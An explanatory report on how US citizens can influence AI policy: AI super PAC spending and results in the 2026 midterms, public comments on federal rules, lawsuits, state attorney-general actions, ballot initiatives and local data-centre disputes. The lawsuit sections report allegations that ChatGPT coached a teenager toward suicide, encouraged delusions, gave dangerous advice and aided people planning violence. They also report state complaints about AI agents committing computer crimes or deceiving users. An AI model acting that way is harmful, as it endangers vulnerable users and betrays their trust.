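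| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future's network | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida 25th District | Public First | For Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | For Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
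| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |

The groups got the result they wanted in 3 of these 12 cases. Party explains the results much better than AI money does, because the Republican lost in 10 of the 11 races, regardless of which side of the AI debate was helping. Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Even effective advertising could fail to save a candidate in a wave that large, so these losses don't prove that the ads had no effect.

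Stan reported that Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That description leaves out Singer and Marques, two Republicans whom Public First had supported. Before the vote, industry-backed groups had complained that safety groups were trying to take credit for wins they hadn't caused. But the industry had little to boast about either, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

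### Why a win rate misleads

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races that Fairshake's candidates were expected to win from the competitive ones. She counted one fewer race.

| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
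| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

The easy races make up 80% of the total, so Fairshake would have had an 80% win rate even if it had lost every competitive race. A committee can raise its win rate by spending small amounts on candidates who are going to win anyway. White found that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported losing candidates, which the win rate doesn't show.

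Even 56% isn't evidence of influence. Someone who picked the winners of 18 evenly matched races by tossing a coin would get at least 10 right about 41% of the time.

Nearly all the candidates backed by two rival AI political networks won their primaries. According to CNBC's figures, 25 of the 26 candidates whom Leading the Future backed in primaries completed by early July won (96%), as did 10 of the 11 backed by Public First (91%). Both networks could win this often because they rarely supported opposing candidates. Their win rates don't show that either was good at changing results.

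Counting primaries and general elections separately can also make a committee's record look better than it is. Leading the Future's network helped Buckhout in her primary, which she won, but she lost in November. She counts as a success in a tally of primaries but as a failure in a tally of new members of Congress.

### Separating AI money from crypto money

Some of the biggest published totals combine crypto and AI money. The widely quoted $250 million consists of $170.5 million from crypto super PACs and $79 million from AI ones. White's early count of competitive races put $74.7 million on the losing side, but about $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio. The combined figures also show 72% of the money going to competitive contests, which is misleading about how AI groups spent in the autumn.

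AI groups spent $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans, but almost all of that gap comes from the Bores race. White appears to count an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats. If so, removing the $21.3 million spent on Bores leaves $28.9 million for Democrats, almost the same as for Republicans.

The industry's side probably spent less than its opponents. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put spending by pro-industry groups at just over $29 million, $18.5 million of it in Republican races and $11 million in Democratic ones. That is less than two-fifths of White's $79 million. The two counts may classify some groups differently, and neither includes nonprofit spending that wasn't reported as election spending. Still, the pattern is quite unlike Washington lobbying, where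 industry employs most of the lobbyists who work on AI.

### What the results can show about cause

Donors often support people who are already likely to win, so a funded candidate's victory doesn't show that the money helped. Committees may also do the opposite and spend most on allies who are in trouble. The $4.8 million for Graham may have gone to her because she was struggling.

Ohio's 2024 and 2026 Senate races show why a single result is weak evidence of what campaign money can do. Crypto super PACs spent $40.1 million on the 2024 race, when Senator Sherrod Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit. In 2026 they spent $64 million on another Ohio Senate race to keep Brown out, and he won. The national mood had changed between the two elections, and neither result can isolate the effect of the ads.

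If AI money made a difference anywhere, it was most likely in primaries. In November most voters can choose by party, and an ad has to overcome their party loyalty. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party and many are little known, so a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising may be the main thing a voter sees. Most of the AI money also went to primaries. Gober's race may be a better example of its influence than Bores's, because the candidate was less famous and the race drew far less attention.

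### Did voters choose on AI?

Voters' worries about AI could have affected the election regardless of what the committees spent. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3% named AI as the country's most important problem. These shares are much smaller than the 21% in Navigator's October poll because Navigator let people choose five issues.

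Carson argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if there are few of them. A small group can decide a close race, but these races weren't close enough. Suppose the 3% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll would otherwise have split evenly between the two candidates, but all voted for the same one because of AI. Half of them would switch candidates, which would move the margin by 3 percentage points. The closest of the five contests with vote shares in the table above, North Carolina's 1st District, had a margin of 3.3 points.

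This estimate leaves out people who voted on electricity bills or jobs and blamed AI for those problems. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits anger over data centres for Democratic victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* makes a similar argument about anxiety over AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argue that people didn't vote on AI alone, but that AI was probably connected to issues that did decide their votes, such as the economy and corruption.

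The day after the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale called AI a newly prominent issue but thought many factors had driven the results. This is the safer reading, because Democrats won almost everywhere, including where AI was hardly discussed, and polls show most voters were thinking mainly about other things.

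### Fear without a fight

Election money can also influence legislators who never face an attack. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, White said before the Bores primary that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to change AI law much and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. If the message works, a politician drops a bill or never writes it, and spending records don't show that the money was the reason.

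Leading the Future poses a weak threat to most House members and a much stronger one to a few. Its remaining $20 million could pay for about two more campaigns like the one against Bores. If it picked targets at random from the 435 House members, each would have less than a 0.5% chance of being attacked. But if only 20 members were leading the push for AI rules and the two targets came from that group, each would face a 10% chance. Those 20 members would also have to write and promote Ruth's testing law.

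The main precedent is the 2024 election spending by Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, and made progress on another bill the industry wanted. Fear of Fairshake may have helped the bills, but they may also have advanced because the president and Congress already favored crypto.

There is less evidence so far that the AI networks' threats have worked. The bills in Congress became stricter during 2026, and several members announced new ones in September, after Bores had lost. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the Bores race as "a genuinely frightening force" and that politicians no longer seemed afraid of it. Hashim expects the November results to make members even less afraid. Both favour stronger rules, but Congress's behaviour fits what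 they say.

Lawmakers can also fear spending by groups that support AI regulation. Public First said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, and Carson told Politico that he would welcome another fight like the one over Bores. A House member thinking of voting against independent testing now has to consider whether that money might go to an opponent in the next primary.

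## Can a public comment change a federal AI rule?

The agency officials who write binding federal rules are not elected, so the public reaches them mainly through written comments. Comments sometimes change rules, mostly in the details, but so far there have been very few binding federal rules on frontier AI to comment on.

### From proposal to final rule

Suppose Congress passes a law telling the Commerce Department to require safety tests before companies release frontier models. The department would normally go through these steps:

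1. It drafts a proposed rule, with a preamble that sets out its legal authority, reasoning and evidence. If the rule is important enough, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft.
2. It publishes the draft in the Federal Register and opens a docket, a public file for the proposal, the supporting documents and the comments.
3. Anyone may comment before the deadline. The law sets no minimum period, but most last 30 to 60 days, according to the advocacy group CASSE's *Eliminating Public Comments*.
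4. Officials read the comments, decide what to change and write replies to the significant ones.
5. OIRA may review the rule again, and the department publishes the final version with its replies.
6. People or companies harmed by the rule can challenge it in court.

Comments get much of their force from the agency's duty to reply, which the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes as part of the required process. Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that, if true, would be a reason to change the rule. A judge asks only whether the department considered the important points and gave sensible reasons, not whether Ruth's idea was better. The law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026) notes that a comment can also reveal a weakness in the agency's reasoning to people who may later sue.

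The agency doesn't have to change anything, however. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, describes this as a right to participate but not to influence. Comments also come late. Agencies used to publish short, vague drafts, but now they often publish fully formed ones, and interest groups may already have lobbied the drafters for months. OIRA can also make changes after the comment period closes. Yackee cites her research with Simon Haeder, which found that the text of final rules that drew lobbying during OIRA's review changed by 18% on average at that stage between 2005 and 2011.

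An agency may skip the comment period if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2012 that agencies that skipped the period often asked for comments after issuing the rule.

### Most AI policy takes another route

Much federal AI policy has instead gone through executive orders, which require no public comment, or requests for information. With a request for information, Ruth would have no draft text to correct, the agency would have no general duty to answer her points, and there would be no final rule to challenge.

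Such requests reach officials early. An agency may use a similar document, an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, before doing much research of its own, according to Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary*. Officials who haven't chosen an approach are probably easier to persuade than those defending a finished draft.

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include and received more than 10,000 comments. The plan, published that July, is a policy document and doesn't bind companies.

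One binding rule on frontier AI reached the proposal stage. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making developers report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. The public had 30 days to comment. Four months later, before the department had finished the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, a decision that public comments on the rule could not have prevented.

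### Who gives agencies evidence about AI?

Tran and colleagues studied what evidence people send when agencies ask about AI. They searched the Federal Register for eight AI-related terms and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets included proposed rules and requests for information.

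These dockets received 13,698 comments, but the researchers analysed only 2,664. They first removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggested they rarely contain much substance. They then removed 582 other items, including unreadable files, extra attachments and near-identical letters. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the short comments, about three-fifths of the total received. The study's findings about individuals therefore cover only the minority who wrote two pages or more.

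To find citations, the researchers marked up 107 comments by hand, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to extract links, footnotes and references from the whole collection. In a check against hand-marked comments, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on type, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. Of the 26,540 citations the researchers classified, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources.

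Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression to compare comments of equal length. The last column below applies their ratios to their estimate of four citations for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
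| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance, but all four cited clearly more than businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Tran and colleagues interpret the trade association result as a division of labour in which companies rely on informal sources and their associations make the legal case. The business row alone therefore understates how much evidence industry supplies.

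More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of these were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. An agency that receives a well-referenced comment from one of them may be getting less independent evidence than it would expect from the number of footnotes.

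The study measures the evidence people supplied but not whether it influenced anyone. Many of the dockets never led to a rule, so the researchers had no outcome to compare with the comments. The regression lists only 26 dockets, perhaps because the cuts left the other 14 with no comments.

### Do agencies change their rules?

Older rules on other subjects provide better evidence of influence because researchers can compare the proposal with the final version. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses sent a larger share of the comments. Officials may have favoured businesses, but businesses may also have sent better evidence or asked for smaller changes.

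An agency can respond to a comment without changing its rule. According to Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect the rule in court while keeping the policy they wanted.

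*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of comments, is more encouraging. It collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and used AI models to match them with agencies' replies and with changes in the rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they replied to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. When an agency modified a provision, it adopted the wording of 11% of the matched comments and the substance of another 12%. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%.

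Those last figures leave out comments on provisions that the agency kept unchanged, and unchanged provisions outnumbered modified ones by more than six to one. A match in wording also doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, since officials may have heard the same idea in a meeting.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) found much weaker signs of influence at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They broke proposed rules into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and found comments on only 684 of them. The EPA revised about 6,300 obligations. Even if it had revised all 684 that drew comments, they would make up only about 11% of the revisions. The rest must have had other causes, such as White House review, lawsuits or reconsideration within the agency.

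That 11% is probably too low. More than half of EPA comments consist only of an attachment, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments, so they probably missed many detailed submissions from organisations. They also found that the EPA revised 69% of obligations with at least five comments, compared with 52% of the others. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

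A comment's chance of success also depends on what it asks for. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer language succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests for a different policy.

### Thousands of copies of one letter

Advocacy groups often ask supporters to send an agency the same letter. Tran and colleagues found two nearly identical comments accusing AI companies of taking creative work without consent, one from an animation artist and the other from the owner of a small business serving the entertainment industry.

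Steven Balla and colleagues studied about 1,000 of these mass comment campaigns, aimed at 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. According to *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, a summary by team member Prasad, the EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the comments from companies and organisations. But on average it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times and to each campaign only three times. The researchers also compared the requested changes with the actual ones on five features of each rule, such as its deadlines and whom it covered, and found a 42% match for organisations and a 26% match for campaigns.

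Copying may not explain the whole gap. Supporters of regulation mostly campaigned for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or more time. Officials may find it easier to extend a deadline than to tighten a pollution limit, whoever asks.

Michael Herz (2021), in *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs*, asks what duplicate comments add if rulemaking isn't a referendum. The Center for Progressive Reform answers that borrowed wording is no reason to dismiss someone's views, since companies pay professionals to draft their comments. That is a fair defence of people who send form letters, but extra copies of the same letter still give officials no new arguments.

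A campaign may achieve more by targeting members of Congress. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that lobbying coalitions were more successful with agencies when they mobilised more members of Congress. But those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions rather than the public interest groups that run most campaigns.

### Burying an agency in information

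The law professor Wendy Wagner proposed in 2010 that companies can gain control of a rulemaking by sending officials large amounts of complex information. She called this information capture, and it is one possible route to regulatory capture. It is possible because officials have a duty to reply to significant points in the comments. If a company sends 500 pages of technical objections, officials have to check all of them for such points or risk losing in court. The company has the money to produce another 500 pages, but a small consumer group can't pay people to read them. Officials end up spending most of their time on the company's concerns.

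Wagner and two colleagues later studied 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. Regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Most changes to the rules favoured the companies. These findings fit the theory, although some of the companies' objections may have been correct.

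Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture in AI policy, since businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. Their main comparison holds comment length constant, while Wagner's theory is about total volume. But businesses and trade associations also cited fewer research articles in total (748 and 443) than civil society groups (1,302) and universities (1,146).

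Citations are still a poor measure of technical information. An AI company could fill 50 pages with its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and officials would have trouble checking them. Agencies also have no general duty to reply to comments on a request for information, and it is that duty that makes flooding an agency worthwhile. The AI data count against the claim that companies overwhelm agencies with research, but a binding rule on frontier models would test that claim much better.

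Spangher and colleagues think their data support Wagner. In their collection, 63% of industry comments were mainly about economic costs and 67% of law firms' comments were mainly about legal questions, while individuals wrote about many different concerns. Agencies have to take costs and legal authority seriously, so companies and their lawyers seem to raise issues that officials must address. But the data don't show that they overwhelmed the officials or drove anyone else out.

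### A weak comment and a strong one

Suppose the Commerce Department's draft rule gives independent evaluators ten working days to test a frontier model before its release. The preamble mentions that evaluators in a pilot project needed 15 to 20 days to run the same tests. Ruth could write this:

> AI is moving too fast and these companies can't be trusted. Please require real safety testing before any model comes out. Our children deserve better.

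Or she could write this:

> Section 12 gives evaluators ten working days, but your pilot took 15 to 20. Evaluators would have to leave out tests, and the draft doesn't say whether a company could then release the model. Please change "ten working days" to "the time needed to complete every required test, and at least 20 working days". If you keep ten days, please explain which tests you expect evaluators to drop. I teach at a public school in Ohio. In March our homework software switched to a new model overnight and we couldn't delay the switch, so we depend on testing before release.

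Officials can answer the first comment by thanking the public for its support. The second identifies a conflict between the rule and the department's own evidence, and a judge might later ask how the department resolved it. It also offers replacement wording that officials could copy. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Ruth's experience at school is also useful because officials may not know about this effect of a release.

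The department could also grant her request without restarting the rulemaking. A final rule has to follow logically from the proposal, so if she asked instead for a full government licensing system, the department would probably need to publish a new proposal and take new comments.

An AI model could help Ruth write her comment by finding the relevant section of the rule, but she would have to supply the story about the homework software. Spangher and colleagues tested several models on real proposed rules and found that only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched a point from a human commenter. The models' comments were also less specific. Personal experience made up 5.8% of the claims in human comments but only 0.8% in GPT-5 mini's.

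She is still unlikely to change the rule. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of all comments to a reply, and agencies fully or partly agreed with 36% of the comments they answered, which suggests that about 6% of comments get a favourable reply. A specific, original comment should do better than this average, which includes form letters. But the department could reply that longer tests would delay useful products, and a court might accept that if the department explained its reasoning.

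Ruth could improve her chances by finding allies unlike her. Maraam Dwidar's research, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. A letter signed by a teachers' union, a cybersecurity company and a parents' group might therefore influence an agency more than three letters from teachers' unions. She could also ask her representative to comment, but the quality of the comment may matter more than the representative's rank. Kinnard (2026) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was no more responsive to committee chairs than to other members of Congress, but responded more to better comments.

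## What can courts, ballot measures and local hearings do?

Ruth doesn't have to wait for Congress or a federal agency, because a judge, a majority of voters or a town board can also make a decision that binds an AI company. Americans have turned to all three since 2025, and so far they have achieved more on chatbots and data centers than on the testing of frontier models.

### Suing over a death

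Adam Raine, a Californian aged 16, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot had coached him. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims:

- two of strict product liability, because ChatGPT allegedly had a defective design and OpenAI failed to warn users
- two of negligence, over the same failures
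- one under California's law against unfair competition
- one of wrongful death, for the family's own loss
- one "survival" claim, for harm that Adam could have sued over himself if he had lived.

Under strict liability, the parents don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This test is familiar, but *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes it as being applied in a new area. Courts developed product liability mainly for physical goods such as cars and power tools, and a company can argue that a conversation isn't a product. The family must also prove that the chatbot helped to cause the death.

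On the day it was sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its formal answer that November, the company denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Other families have sued. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Grouping cases saves time but doesn't decide who is right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' description of eight of the cases, five of which involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

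In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, which the group expected to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). A mother and her two children also filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data. A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. In April, a judge refused to dismiss that case or pause it until the state cases finish (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

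A family with a strong case can often sue without paying a lawyer up front, since injury lawyers commonly take a share of any award. But a lawsuit can last for years, and the family has to hand over private records and relive the death in public. The company has to hand over records too, and the family can demand internal emails and test results that a public comment could not force the company to disclose.

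### Why courts suit past harm better than future catastrophe

A person can't sue OpenAI in federal court just because they fear its next model. They need "standing", which requires a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that people who feared government surveillance lacked standing because they couldn't show that the harm was "certainly impending". State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are looser, but most injury claims still require the plaintiff to show actual harm.

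Judges can sometimes act earlier. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT, saying he would use it to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had already suspended the account. The judge ordered the company to keep it locked for several weeks and to give the woman's lawyers the chat logs. The woman could name the person she feared and explain why he was dangerous to her in particular. Ruth shares her fear of an untested model with 130 million other households, so a judge could not easily distinguish her danger from theirs.

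Lawsuits also influence companies before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. This works badly for the largest accidents. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage:

- Expected harm to the public: 0.001 × $20 trillion = $20 billion
- The most the developer can expect to pay: 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

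A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of being sued covers only a fortieth of the risk. A $1 billion safety test that removed the danger would save the public far more than it cost, but the company would lose money by running it. If the disaster killed everyone, no one could sue. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover all of a loss that large. A rule that requires testing before release avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the company's ability to pay damages.

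### State attorneys general

A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue a company under consumer protection law for making false claims, usually without proving that any particular customer suffered a loss. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts now have similar cases. All but Arizona's attorney general are Republicans, like the president, who has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The suits rely mostly on general laws against deception and on privacy law, which makes them harder to attack as AI regulation.

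The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they weren't. The complaints describe chatbots that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were planning suicide or violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A spokesman said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

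The suits are at an early stage, but a recent settlement suggests what they could achieve. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state. Social media companies had already suffered major legal losses in Los Angeles and New Mexico, according to Issue One. Levy notes that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, so a company that settles can become an ally for a law that covers the others too.

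Parts of the October complaints come closer to Ruth's worry. They describe the danger of AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. They also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, so a voluntary promise could have legal consequences. But deception law only punishes companies for false statements, so a developer that never promised to test its models couldn't be punished under it for not testing them. Companies may respond by promising less.

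Attorneys general also oversee charities. Because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, California had power over the company that it does not have over developers that were never charities. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and after an 18-month investigation the state obtained concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

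### From a lawsuit to a law

Adam Raine's death also led to SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Companies can face liability if they don't take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. A future plaintiff may therefore be able to rely on a duty written into law instead of arguing from general principles, as the Raines have to.

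OpenAI supported the bill after helping to shape it. It had lobbied against a similar bill in 2025, which Newsom vetoed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks. Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. The Raine case probably made OpenAI more willing to compromise, but legislators were already working on the subject, and the company also faced a possible ballot measure.

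### The price of a place on the ballot

The petition route to a popular vote, known as an initiative, exists in 23 states, according to the government relations firm MultiState. There is no national version. Supporters file a text, officials check its form, and supporters then have to collect enough valid signatures from registered voters:

| Proposal | Valid signatures needed |
| --- | --- |
| California statute | 546,651 |
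| California constitutional amendment | 874,641 |
| Ohio limit on data centres | About 413,000, from at least half the counties |
| Massachusetts conditions for data centres | 74,574 |

Money matters most at this stage. Suppose a campaign for a California statute pays $10 a signature and a quarter of the signatures are invalid. It would need to collect about 729,000 signatures, which would cost $7.3 million before any advertising. OpenAI could easily pay that, but Ruth would need a rich donor or thousands of volunteers.

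The Carnegie Endowment noted that ballot initiatives on technology used to be rare, but *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules* (Wolffe) counted five pending in California by December 2025 that could regulate AI. In two rival measures, Common Sense Media proposed banning some AI products for children, while OpenAI proposed rules that largely repeated existing law. Under both texts, if both measures passed, the one with more votes would prevail, CalMatters (2026) reported. A company can therefore defeat a strict measure without campaigning against child safety, by proposing a milder one that wins slightly more votes.

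OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. The joint measure required independent audits of chatbots for risks to children, with reports to the attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. But it dropped private citizens' right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

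Other child-safety groups objected that Common Sense had negotiated alone and feared that a narrow definition of "severe harms" would leave out emotional distress. John Bennett, who led one of these groups, said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that if voters passed the measure, legislators could change it only by a two-thirds vote, even if chatbots developed new dangers within a year. Common Sense answered that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it. The legislature acted first, with Adam's Law.

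In Ohio, the citizens' group Conserve Ohio proposed banning data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The Ohio State Farm Office (2026) explains that the group had until 1 July to collect signatures. Even if it had started on 16 March, when the state certified an early step, it would have needed almost 3,900 valid signatures a day. In June the group postponed the measure to 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval*.

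Ruth could try the same route for her testing rule. Conserve Ohio sought a constitutional amendment, which requires signatures equal to 10% of the last vote for governor. An ordinary statute needs only 3% to go before the legislature, and another 3% to reach the ballot if legislators don't pass it within four months. But the legislature could repeal the statute the following year by an ordinary vote. Companies could also challenge it in court, perhaps with the Justice Department's help, or Congress could override it.

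### Data centres on the ballot in November 2026

Local measures need far fewer signatures, and they have become more common. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November. The industry won in only one town, Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Citizens started more than half of the measures, and 77% of voters sided against data centres.

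That 77% isn't representative of the whole country, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. The measures also varied in strength. The tracker Mahoney links to, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes nonbinding advisory questions and requirements that voters approve future projects, although he writes that voters in the other places either banned construction or halted planned projects.

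In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer proposed an $8 billion data centre campus of 11 buildings on the city-owned site of a former General Motors plant. Opponents wrote an initiative that would require voters' approval for any project there costing more than $450 million, according to Ballotpedia (2026). The initiative would still allow data centres, but a developer would have to persuade voters as well as the council.

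A vote can also come too late to affect the project that prompted it. In Port Washington, another Wisconsin city, voters decided that certain tax incentives for developers would need their approval. In *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, Krawczyk (2026) describes the vote as a response to unwanted construction.

### Stopping a building

Most data centre disputes never reach a ballot. If a company wanted to build on farmland near Ruth, it would usually ask the local government to rezone the land. Officials would publish a notice and write to the neighbours, a planning commission would hold a hearing and make a recommendation, and elected officials would vote. Ruth could speak for a few minutes at no cost. In much of Ohio, residents can also force a referendum on a rezoning if they collect enough signatures quickly. But if the land already has the right zoning, officials may have to approve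 any project that meets the written standards, no matter how many people object.

Project Blue, a data centre proposed near Tucson, Arizona, needed several government approvals. Many residents first heard of it in June 2025, when the developer, Beale Infrastructure, sought to buy 290 acres of county land for the site. County officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and would not name the company that planned to use the data centre. On 17 June the county's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell and rezone the land. Beale also wanted Tucson to annex the site so that the city could supply its water. Residents packed public meetings to object to the amount of water and electricity the data centre would use, and on 6 August the city council voted unanimously against annexation.

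The residents had won within two months, but Beale kept the site. It switched to a cooling system that needed much less water and negotiated a contract with the local electric company. State regulators approved the contract in December. The city had been able to refuse to supply its water, but the site was outside its borders, so it had no power over the project once the project no longer needed that water.

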